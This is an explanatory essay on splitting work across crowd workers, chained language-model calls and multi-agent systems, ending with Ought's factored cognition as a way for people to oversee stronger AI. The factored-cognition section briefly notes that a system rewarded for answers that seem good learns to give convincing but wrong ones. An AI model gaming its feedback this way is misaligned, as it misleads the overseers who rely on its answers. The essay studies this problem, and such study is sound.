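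They also noticed that people and models responded differently to instructions. The model reacted strongly to requests such as "more diverse", while people were better at balancing two conflicting goals. The form a crowd worker fills in can also restrict what they do. Soylent's workers could edit only the part of the paragraph that contained the marked passage, whereas a model receives such a restriction as text and may ignore it.

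### Building a taxonomy with 18,900 calls

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, to adapt three crowd workflows: Cascade for building taxonomies, Soylent for shortening text and Mechanical Novel for writing short stories. They compared each workflow with prompting the model for the finished product in one step.

| | Cascade | Soylent | Mechanical Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
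| Average calls per result | 18,898 | 127 | 2,398 |
| Average time, chain | 44 minutes | 105 seconds | 24 minutes |
| Average time, single prompt | 24 seconds | 9 seconds | 22 seconds |

For the taxonomies, the researchers used three lists of 67 to 100 nouns, such as the names of objects in photographs. In most calls, the model judged whether one item belonged in one category. The original workflow showed workers eight items at a time. With several items in one call, the model tried to find categories that covered more than one of them, so the researchers gave it one item per call.

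About 84 percent of the 129 taxonomies from single prompts left out at least one item, and together the taxonomies contained 51 items that were not on the lists. The chain left out nothing and could not add items, because ordinary code kept the list and the model only answered questions about it. The chain's taxonomies were also more detailed, with 19 to 24 categories compared with two to eight from single prompts. The two methods were similar on other errors, such as putting an item in the wrong category.

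Much of this advantage may be achievable with far fewer than 18,900 calls. A program can compare a finished taxonomy with the original list, delete the invented items, and prompt the model to place the missing ones. The researchers did not test this repair, which would probably have solved the problem of lost items but would not have made the taxonomies more detailed.

### Controlling the length of a text

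The shortening chain gave users closer control over length. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues took 100 news articles of more than 500 words and tried to cut them to targets between 100 and 500 words. A single prompt without a target produced about 126 words on average. Stating the target in the prompt helped considerably, especially for short versions, but longer versions were still imprecise. The chain came closest to the long targets and had trouble with the short ones, because trimming phrases can only shorten an article so far. As in the original Soylent, users could also move between lengths without requesting new text.

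The researchers also tried putting the find, fix and verify steps into one prompt. The single prompt took 44 seconds instead of the chain's 105 and behaved similarly, but hit the target lengths less accurately. Some of the benefit therefore came from telling the model how to do the job, which does not require separate calls.

The researchers ran both methods on the five texts from the original Soylent study and judged the writing without knowing which method had produced it. The chain's versions were grammatical, but some had abrupt transitions or endings because the model had edited parts of the text separately, without seeing how the other parts would change. The single prompt was better at merging sentences, and the chain was better at keeping the author's voice. The model mostly edited whole sentences, with 36 such edits and 12 to phrases, whereas the crowd had made 12 edits to whole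 sentences and 42 to phrases.

The chain did better on perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model and is often lower for fluent writing. The chain averaged 11.7, compared with 15.4 for the plain single prompt and 12.3 for the one with a target length. But perplexity also tends to fall as a text gets longer, and it does not directly measure whether one paragraph follows from another.

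The test left out an obvious alternative. With the same 127 calls, a requester could have asked for dozens of complete shortened versions, counted the words in each, and kept the ones closest to the target length. The requester could then have used a few more calls to compare those versions for quality.

### What the story votes show

For the third workflow, the model wrote a story of four scenes and then revised it in five rounds of suggesting and making changes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used five story ideas, including one about a man alone in a runaway hot air balloon. MTurk workers compared the chain's stories with those from a single prompt and voted on seven qualities. The last column below gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each voter had chosen between the two at random.

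| Quality | Votes for the chain | Votes for the single prompt | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality | 137 | 63 | less than 0.1% |
| Imagery | 124 | 76 | about 0.1% |
| Style | 118 | 82 | 1% |
| Overall | 112 | 88 | 10% |
| Technical quality | 97 | 103 | 72% |
| Coherence | 97 | 103 | 72% |
| Plot | 93 | 107 | 36% |

The chain's lead on originality and imagery is too large to be explained by chance. Its lead on style is less certain, because when seven results are tested, it is more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. The chain's overall lead of 112 votes to 88 could easily be due to chance, and so could the single prompt's small leads on coherence and plot.

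These calculations treat the votes as independent, but they concern only five pairs of stories. Even if two hundred people establish that one balloon story is more vivid than another, the chain might not win on the next idea. Length may also have affected the votes. In a related test of stories with different plot elements, the chain's stories averaged 643 words and the single prompt's averaged 276. If the stories in the vote differed as much, the chain's stories had more room for imagery.

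The researchers' own reading of the stories gives better evidence that coherence was a problem. Three of the chain's stories revealed the same information more than once. In another case, "she" referred confusingly to two characters, and one plot jumped to a new time and place because the workflow had never selected a scene for editing. The researchers attributed such faults to revising one scene at a time with only a summary of the rest. They had worked this way because the whole process would not fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Newer models have much larger windows, so a designer could now show the model the whole story at every step.

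### Repeated answers and self-checking

Many crowd workflows depend on workers having different knowledge and habits, but repeated calls to one model all draw on the same training. In the story experiment, the model's early suggestions for changes were generic and repetitive. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues listed the earlier suggestions and told the model to avoid them, its new suggestions seemed to follow them more closely. They eventually had the model screen each suggestion for overlap with earlier ones and for other faults, which removed 43 of 100. They did not systematically test how much repeated answers varied.

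Collecting many drafts and choosing the best is less useful when the drafts vary less. If the quality of any two drafts has a correlation of 0.9, a perfect judge choosing the best of six gains only 0.40 standard deviations over an average draft, compared with 1.27 if the drafts were independent. Choosing from thirty of the correlated drafts would gain only 0.65. A designer can increase variety by changing the prompt, using several different models, or raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random.

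Voting also works less well when workers make the same errors. He and colleagues sometimes got more accurate labels by adding the crowd's answers to GPT-4's. A second answer from GPT-4 would have been less likely to supply knowledge that the first one lacked.

Studies in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' review disagree about having a model check its own work. Some found that it improved results, while others found that models tended to agree with their earlier answers even when those were wrong. Ordinary code is more reliable for the checks it can do. In the shortening chain, the model sometimes proposed cutting phrases that were not in the text, so a program confirmed that each phrase existed, that its replacement was shorter, and that quotations were unchanged. In the taxonomy chain, prompts failed to stop the model from making categories too broad, so a program deleted any category containing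 "and", "or", a comma or a slash. Such rules can also do harm. The story chain rejected any edit that made the text more than one and a half times as long, which threw out many descriptive passages.

One clear advantage of models is that a program can ask again immediately and at little cost. If a step succeeds 70 percent of the time and a program can recognise success, the step will need 1.4 calls on average, and five attempts will be enough 99.8 percent of the time.

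The low price of repeating a model call matters most in long chains of steps. If a job has 1,000 steps and the model gets each one right 99.9 percent of the time, it will get all of them right only 37 percent of the time. If errors were independent, asking three times at each step and taking the majority answer would raise this to 99.7 percent, with three times as many calls. But if the model reliably gets even one step wrong, it will make the same mistake all three times and the whole job will fail.

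### One model against a team at equal cost

By 2026, many designers had moved from fixed chains to multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model, called agents, each have their own instructions and exchange messages. These systems closely resemble crowd workflows. Comparing them with a single call is even less fair, because the extra calls also allow more reasoning, and a single model can often do better when it reasons at length before answering.

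Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled for this by giving one agent and five kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens. Tokens are the words and parts of words that a model processes, and thinking tokens are those it writes while reasoning, before its final answer. The researchers used two sets of questions that require combining several facts, and four models from 2025, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are the average results with 500 thinking tokens:

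| Design | How it works | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent uses the whole budget | 39.0% |
| Debate | Two agents answer, then criticise each other | 38.0% |
| Sequence | A planner divides the question into steps, and each agent passes its result on | 37.6% |
| Roles | Two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic work separately | 36.5% |
| Parallel subtasks | Agents solve separate parts, and another combines them | 34.2% |
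| Best of several | Agents answer independently, and a judge chooses | 31.0% |

The differences among the first few rows are small. Tran and Kiela report that at every budget above the smallest, a single agent was either the best or statistically indistinguishable from the best, and it used fewer thinking tokens. At the smallest budget, 100 tokens, debating agents averaged 37.0 percent and the plain single agent 29.0 percent, but no design had enough tokens for useful reasoning.

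In one exception, two of the team designs using Gemini 2.5 Pro with a budget of 500 tokens answered 66 percent of a question set correctly, while the single agent answered 60 percent. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini models did not consistently follow the requested budgets. A single call produced much less visible reasoning than its budget allowed, and a team produced more by making several calls, so the team's lead may have come from the extra reasoning.

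A stricter accounting would also include messages. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) argues that the right rival for a team is the best single agent at the same total cost. A message of *m* tokens costs about 2*m*, since one agent has to write it and another has to read it. For a sequence with *L* handoffs in which each agent uses *x* tokens for its own work, the total is roughly

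(*L* + 1)*x* + 2*mL*.

A team of five agents with four handoffs, 1,000 tokens of work per agent and 500-token messages uses 9,000 tokens, including 4,000 for communication. A single agent compared with this team should therefore get 9,000 tokens instead of 5,000. Tran and Kiela counted only thinking tokens, which if anything favoured the teams.

Tran and Kiela cite other work that is consistent with their findings. They report that Kim and colleagues (2025) found that, with equal computation, agent teams helped mainly with weaker models or harder tasks, and that the benefits shrank and sometimes reversed as the underlying model improved. Cemri and colleagues (2025) catalogued the ways teams fail, including drifting from the task and losing information between agents.

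### When splitting still helps

Tran and Kiela also give a mathematical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. A result called the data processing inequality states that

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Nothing in a summary can reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises. If a summary of *Hard Feelings* leaves out the snow, someone who reads only the summary cannot work out why the dead man felt warm.

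The inequality guarantees an advantage only for an ideal reader that makes perfect use of everything in *C*. Real models can overlook a fact in the middle of a long document or get distracted by irrelevant text. If a single agent uses its material badly enough, a team that reads it in smaller portions and passes on the relevant facts may do better. The inequality also doesn't account for the effort of working out an answer. The subtotals on a receipt, for example, add no information to the prices, but they make the total easier to calculate. A single agent can also write down such intermediate results, so they are not a reason to use a team.

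Splitting therefore makes most sense when the material is too long or too cluttered for one agent to use well. It can also help when a program can check each piece, as in *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes verified code, meaning code with a proof that it meets its specification. One version divides the proof into subgoals for several agents that share their progress. On a set of problems called Clever, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the model, giving more calls to one copy of this version was better than starting a second copy from scratch up to about 1,200 calls. For agents working in sequence, the limit was about 22 calls.

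This shows that the subgoals helped the system make use of a large budget, although the crossover points alone do not show which version solved more problems at a given price. Proofs also suit this approach unusually well because later agents can rely on a subgoal once the system has proved it, whereas a section of an essay may need rewriting when the next section changes.

Some reasons for splitting work are unrelated to accuracy. Agents that work on independent parts at the same time can finish sooner, and a user may want to inspect or change an intermediate result, such as an outline. In the taxonomy experiment, someone could adjust the number of categories without running the model again. But a requester should first give a single agent the whole budget if the question fits easily into one prompt.

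### Workers who passed their tasks to a model

Requesters who still hired people could not be sure of avoiding language models. Around 1 June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West hired 44 MTurk workers to summarise the abstracts of medical papers for a dollar each (*Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a program to distinguish summaries that people had written before such models were common from ones that ChatGPT had produced, then ran it on the workers' 46 different summaries.

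The program classified 21 of the summaries (46 percent) as the work of a model at a 50 percent confidence threshold, and 15 (33 percent) at a 98 percent threshold. The often-quoted range of 33 to 46 percent comes from these two thresholds. The uncertainty is wider than that range because there were so few summaries, and the two confidence intervals together run from 20 to 61 percent.

Records of the workers' keystrokes gave some support to the estimate. All 15 summaries that passed the stricter threshold involved pasted text, but only five summaries were typed without pasting, so this would happen by chance about one time in eight. Stronger support came from the 13 pasted summaries that contained little text from the original abstract, ten of which passed the threshold. Veselovsky and colleagues deliberately chose a task that was tedious for people and easy for a model, so the share for other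 tasks may have been much lower.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and their co-authors reported similar results from Prolific, a market designed for research, in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2025). In their first study, they estimated that about a third of 161 workers had used a model for the same kind of summary. This study took place only four to six weeks after the one on MTurk, so it confirms the finding on another site but does not show how usage changed later.

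They then randomly assigned 720 workers to different ways of discouraging model use. Without any restriction, the estimated share was 27.6 percent. It fell to 15.9 percent when they directly asked workers not to use a model and showed the abstract as an image that workers could not copy. Asking people to write "in your own words" made no clear difference. Workers' own reports were also unreliable, as only 11 admitted using a model out of 31 who had almost certainly done so, based on signs such as an impossibly short working time.

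The summaries that appeared to come from models kept more of the abstracts' important keywords (40 percent compared with 31 percent), but they were also more alike. A requester who wants one good summary may not mind the similarity, but could have bought the summary directly from the model. The similarity is a bigger problem for a workflow that treats agreement between workers as evidence. If a third of workers use the same model, they will form a majority in about 20 percent of five-worker groups.

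## How far crowd results bear on factored cognition

Crowd researchers split work into small tasks because strangers on MTurk would rarely take on large ones. Some AI safety researchers study the same kind of division because they want people to be able to check the work of an AI system that is better at the job than they are. The idea is to break each hard question into parts that a person can judge.

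### The hypothesis and its purpose

Andreas Stuhlmüller founded Ought, a non-profit, to find ways to apply machine learning to open-ended questions, such as whether to have a particular medical procedure. Researchers at the time knew how to train a system only if they had a clear measure of success or could easily give feedback on its answers. Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* explains why two obvious methods would fail on harder questions. A system trained to imitate people's solutions is limited by their quality. A system rewarded for answers that seem good learns to produce such answers even when they are wrong.

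Factored cognition is a possible way around this. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of yourself. Each copy is as capable and motivated as you are and also has 15 minutes. One level of copies adds 25 hours of work. If each copy can delegate to another 100, the two levels together add 2,525 hours, more than a year of full-time work, although nobody works for more than 15 minutes.

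Paul Christiano, whose work Ought built on, described an unlimited version of factored cognition called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". A person answers a question with help from a machine that answers exactly as that person would with the same machine to consult. Nobody can build this, but Christiano proposed approximating it by training. A person answers questions with an AI system's help, and researchers train the system to give the same answers quickly by itself. The person then works with the improved system, and the cycle repeats. The person only has to judge small steps, even if the system eventually answers questions far beyond the person's own ability.

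All this depends on whether long thinking can be divided into short steps that need little context. Ought treats this as a problem of algorithm design. *H* is a helpful person who receives a piece of text, works for at most 15 minutes, returns another piece of text and remembers nothing afterwards. An algorithm *f*(*x*, *n*) takes a task *x* and may call on *H* up to *n* times. The strongest form of the hypothesis is that some simple *f* can solve any task as well as any other method if *n* is large enough. Ought expects this to be false, because it would mean that short contributions could replace everything people learn over years of study. A weaker version that covered most of the questions that matter would still be useful.

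Ought describes its question as one about crowdsourcing without a principal-agent problem, the conflict that arises when workers' interests differ from those of the person they work for. In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans call the resemblance to crowdsourcing superficial but still consider crowdsourcing a useful source of evidence.

### Programmers in ten-minute turns

Goldhaber and Evans ran their own experiment with Ought from September to November 2018. They had 103 volunteer programmers work on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. Each programmer had ten minutes, then passed a shared document and the code to someone who had not seen the problem.

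In 48 hours of work, the players started 40 problems and solved four. The researchers thought one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so even at 90 minutes each, 48 hours would have been enough for 32. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the relay, because 15 of the problems had chains of five people or fewer and received less than an hour of work. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that the relay was probably less efficient, since they had not run a rigorous comparison and the players had little practice.

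In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a mistake in one line of code was still there at the end. One participant recalled ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and said reading everything sometimes took the whole turn. This participant made the most progress when earlier players had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

These players were skilled volunteers, so low pay cannot explain the result. But they could open all the earlier work and lacked only the time to read it. The experiment therefore tests short turns more than it tests the separate, context-free tasks in Ought's hypothesis.

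Ought later ran an experiment closer to supervision, in which participants saw one step of an argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps. They could identify some invalid arguments, because an argument for a false claim sometimes needed an implausible step. This modestly supports the idea that people can check parts of an argument without seeing the whole.

### Why crowds are an imperfect test

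MTurk workers were very different from Ought's ideal assistants. The median task in Hara and colleagues' records took 41 seconds, while *H* has about 15 minutes. *Being A Turker* (Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues, 2014) studied a workers' forum and described its members as economic actors who worked out which requesters and jobs were worth their time. A worker who has to weigh a three-cent task this way has little reason to reread the instructions. Failures caused by haste therefore make dividing work look less effective than it would be with capable, motivated workers.

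On the other hand, the help that designers build into crowd workflows makes division look better. CrowdForge's researchers knew what a city guide should contain and revised the workflow's steps until they worked. The researchers who had crowds solve a murder mystery told them to sort the facts into means, motive and opportunity. Designers can't give this kind of help with a question that nobody yet knows how to approach. Turkomatic, in which workers planned the division themselves, is closer to the hypothesis, and it was only partly successful without supervision. Experts could instead write a manual on dividing questions and train workers to follow it, but this would amount to designing a workflow for every kind of question at once.

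Many crowd products were also matters of taste. Paragraphs that are good individually may not fit together, a problem that does not arise when adding correct sums. Results from writing and editing may therefore understate how well division works on questions with right answers. This gives Ought's case only limited support, because its example tasks include some without clear right answers, such as investing $100,000 to do the most social good. Ought concedes that a person cannot tell which of two proposed solutions to a complex task is better just by looking at them, and Soylent's voters let many bad rewrites through even though their job was much easier.

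Crowd workflows paid for five votes on a question partly to guard against careless workers. Factored cognition with motivated workers would need fewer votes, so the crowd costs look too high as estimates for it. But each extra vote would also help less, because Ought assumes that all workers have the same background knowledge, while people in a crowd know different things.

### How errors grow in a deep tree

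Crowd workflows usually had only a few levels, partly because the platforms treated microtasks as indivisible. *Subcontracting Microwork* (Bigham, Brewer and colleagues, 2017) pointed out this limitation and proposed letting workers subcontract parts of a task to others.

Depth matters because errors build up. Suppose that each worker splits a question in two, and that the answer is right only if the worker's own step and both sub-answers are right. If each step is right with probability *a*, a tree with *d* levels below the top gives the right answer with probability

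*a* raised to the power 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1.

A program can protect against errors by sending each sub-question to three workers, each with a separate tree below them, and taking the majority answer. If an answer at one level is right with probability *q*, an answer one level up is then right with probability

*a* × (3*q*² − 2*q*³)².

| Levels below the top | 99% accurate steps, asked once | 99%, asked three times | 90% accurate steps, asked once | 90%, asked three times |
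|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 99% | 73% | 85% |
| 3 | 86% | 99% | 21% | 71% |
| 6 | 28% | 99% | under 0.1% | 7% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 99% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

With three answers per question, the threshold is about 95 percent accuracy on each worker's own step. Above it, the final answer stays at least 90 percent accurate however deep the tree is, while below it a deep enough tree always fails. A one-level workflow can therefore succeed with workers who make too many mistakes for a deep tree, and a deep tree that fails with ordinary workers can succeed with slightly more careful ones.

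The calculation assumes that workers make mistakes independently, which copies of one person would not do. With ten levels, the protection also raises the number of answers needed from 2,047 to about 73 million. To avoid needing so many answers, Christiano's scheme trains a system to imitate a small tree before building the next level on top of it.

EleutherAI's *factored cognition* tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on arithmetic with nested brackets. With one level of nesting, the model got 66 percent right when it worked in steps and 15 percent when it answered directly. With three levels, the figures were 17 and 2 percent. Working in steps became less reliable as nesting deepened, but it went from about four times as accurate as answering directly to about eleven times. Newer models are far better at arithmetic, so only the pattern is still of interest.

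### Would better workers have prevented the failures?

A bad outline spoiled one of CrowdForge's articles about New York. A better worker, such as an experienced travel writer, would probably have avoided it, but the workflow had no way to recover from a mistake in the outline, however good the later writers were. Recovery is easier in Ought's thought experiment, because a person sees each assistant's answer immediately and can respond by asking something else.

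Two of Soylent's workers made cuts to the same sentence that didn't fit together. Two professional editors could have made the same mistake if neither could see the other's work. The fault came from how the work was divided, and it was easy to repair because one person could have read the finished sentence in a few seconds. The same fault would be much harder to find between two chapters of a book.

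Workers write subtasks that only restate the task, such as "Write the essay", partly because they lack skill. A capable worker who understands why the task needs dividing would do better on an essay. On a hard enough problem, though, even an expert may do no better. A mathematician asked to divide the proof of an unsolved conjecture might write "find the main idea" and "work out the details", which leaves nearly all the difficulty in one subtask. More capable workers could divide harder problems, but not necessarily all of them.

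### An experiment to separate the two causes

To find out whether workers or division cause the failures, researchers could run one workflow with two kinds of workers, and let half of each group see the whole task. Suppose that the four groups gave these shares of correct answers:

| | See only their own piece | See the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 40% | 50% |
| Experts | 60% | 90% |

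In this invented example, hiring experts helps even when they see only their own pieces, so some of the crowd's failures came from the workers. But the experts still lose 30 percentage points because they cannot see the whole. If experts who saw only their own pieces had reached 88 percent, poor work would have been the main problem.

All four groups should have the same budget, including the time they spend reading. A fifth condition should give one expert the entire budget. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* starts from a similar setup, in which one worker receives the task and their answer is returned, but here the worker would have more than 15 minutes. The questions should have answers that researchers can check, and should take too long to solve in a single short turn. Someone who has not seen the answers should decide how to divide the work, or the designer's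 knowledge of them will help the workers.

Running such an experiment with people would be expensive. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 70 percent, it would need about 350 questions per condition. At an hour per question and $27 an hour, the average rate in the flash organizations, each expert condition would cost about $9,500.

Testing factored cognition with strong language models would be cheaper and in some ways better. A model call takes and returns text and has no memory of other calls unless the program supplies it, much like Ought's *H*. Tran and Kiela's comparison at equal budgets comes close to such a test, but it would need repeating with material too long for one prompt.

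### Why researchers left microtasks

After several years of splitting work into microtasks, some crowd researchers turned to teams whose members could talk to one another and change the plan. A sceptic can argue that they did so because the context needed for complex work cannot be divided, and that this already answers the question of whether factored cognition can work. In an engineering project, for example, the best remedy for a faulty laser may be a change to the software, which only someone who understands both will notice. Ten engineers can build something that none of them could build alone, but they spend much of their time explaining their parts to each other, which a hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each could not do.

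A sceptic can accept that factories divide work successfully and still doubt factored cognition, because using it to supervise AI would require nearly every important question to be divisible, including those that come up while answering others. Large trees could also favour persuasive errors, even if everyone is honest. If workers pass on the answers they find most convincing, an exciting false claim may get further up the tree than a dull correction. Crowd experiments were too small to show how serious this would be.

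Defenders can reply that researchers had other reasons to leave. Web design and programming require skills that few MTurk workers had, and a worker earning $2 an hour cannot spend long thinking. Gureckis (2021), in *Mechanical Turk*, also noted complaints from academic researchers that their data had recently become worse, and recalled a similar panic about bots in 2018. An AI system made of many copies of one model would avoid some difficulties of a human organisation. The copies need not compete for promotion, and once developers have taught the model an elaborate procedure, every copy can follow it.

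A decline in MTurk's data cannot explain the original move to teams, because Retelny and colleagues published their first study of flash teams in 2014, years before those complaints. Lack of skill can explain some of that move, but Retelny also gave the difficulty of dividing the work as a reason.

Experiments with skilled workers are therefore more informative than the history of the field. Aghayi and LaToza's developers got less done per hour in microtasks than when working alone, even with purpose-built interfaces. The relay players had no such preparation and solved few of their problems. The results suggest that dividing work hurts performance even when the workers are capable, but less so when someone has already found self-contained pieces.
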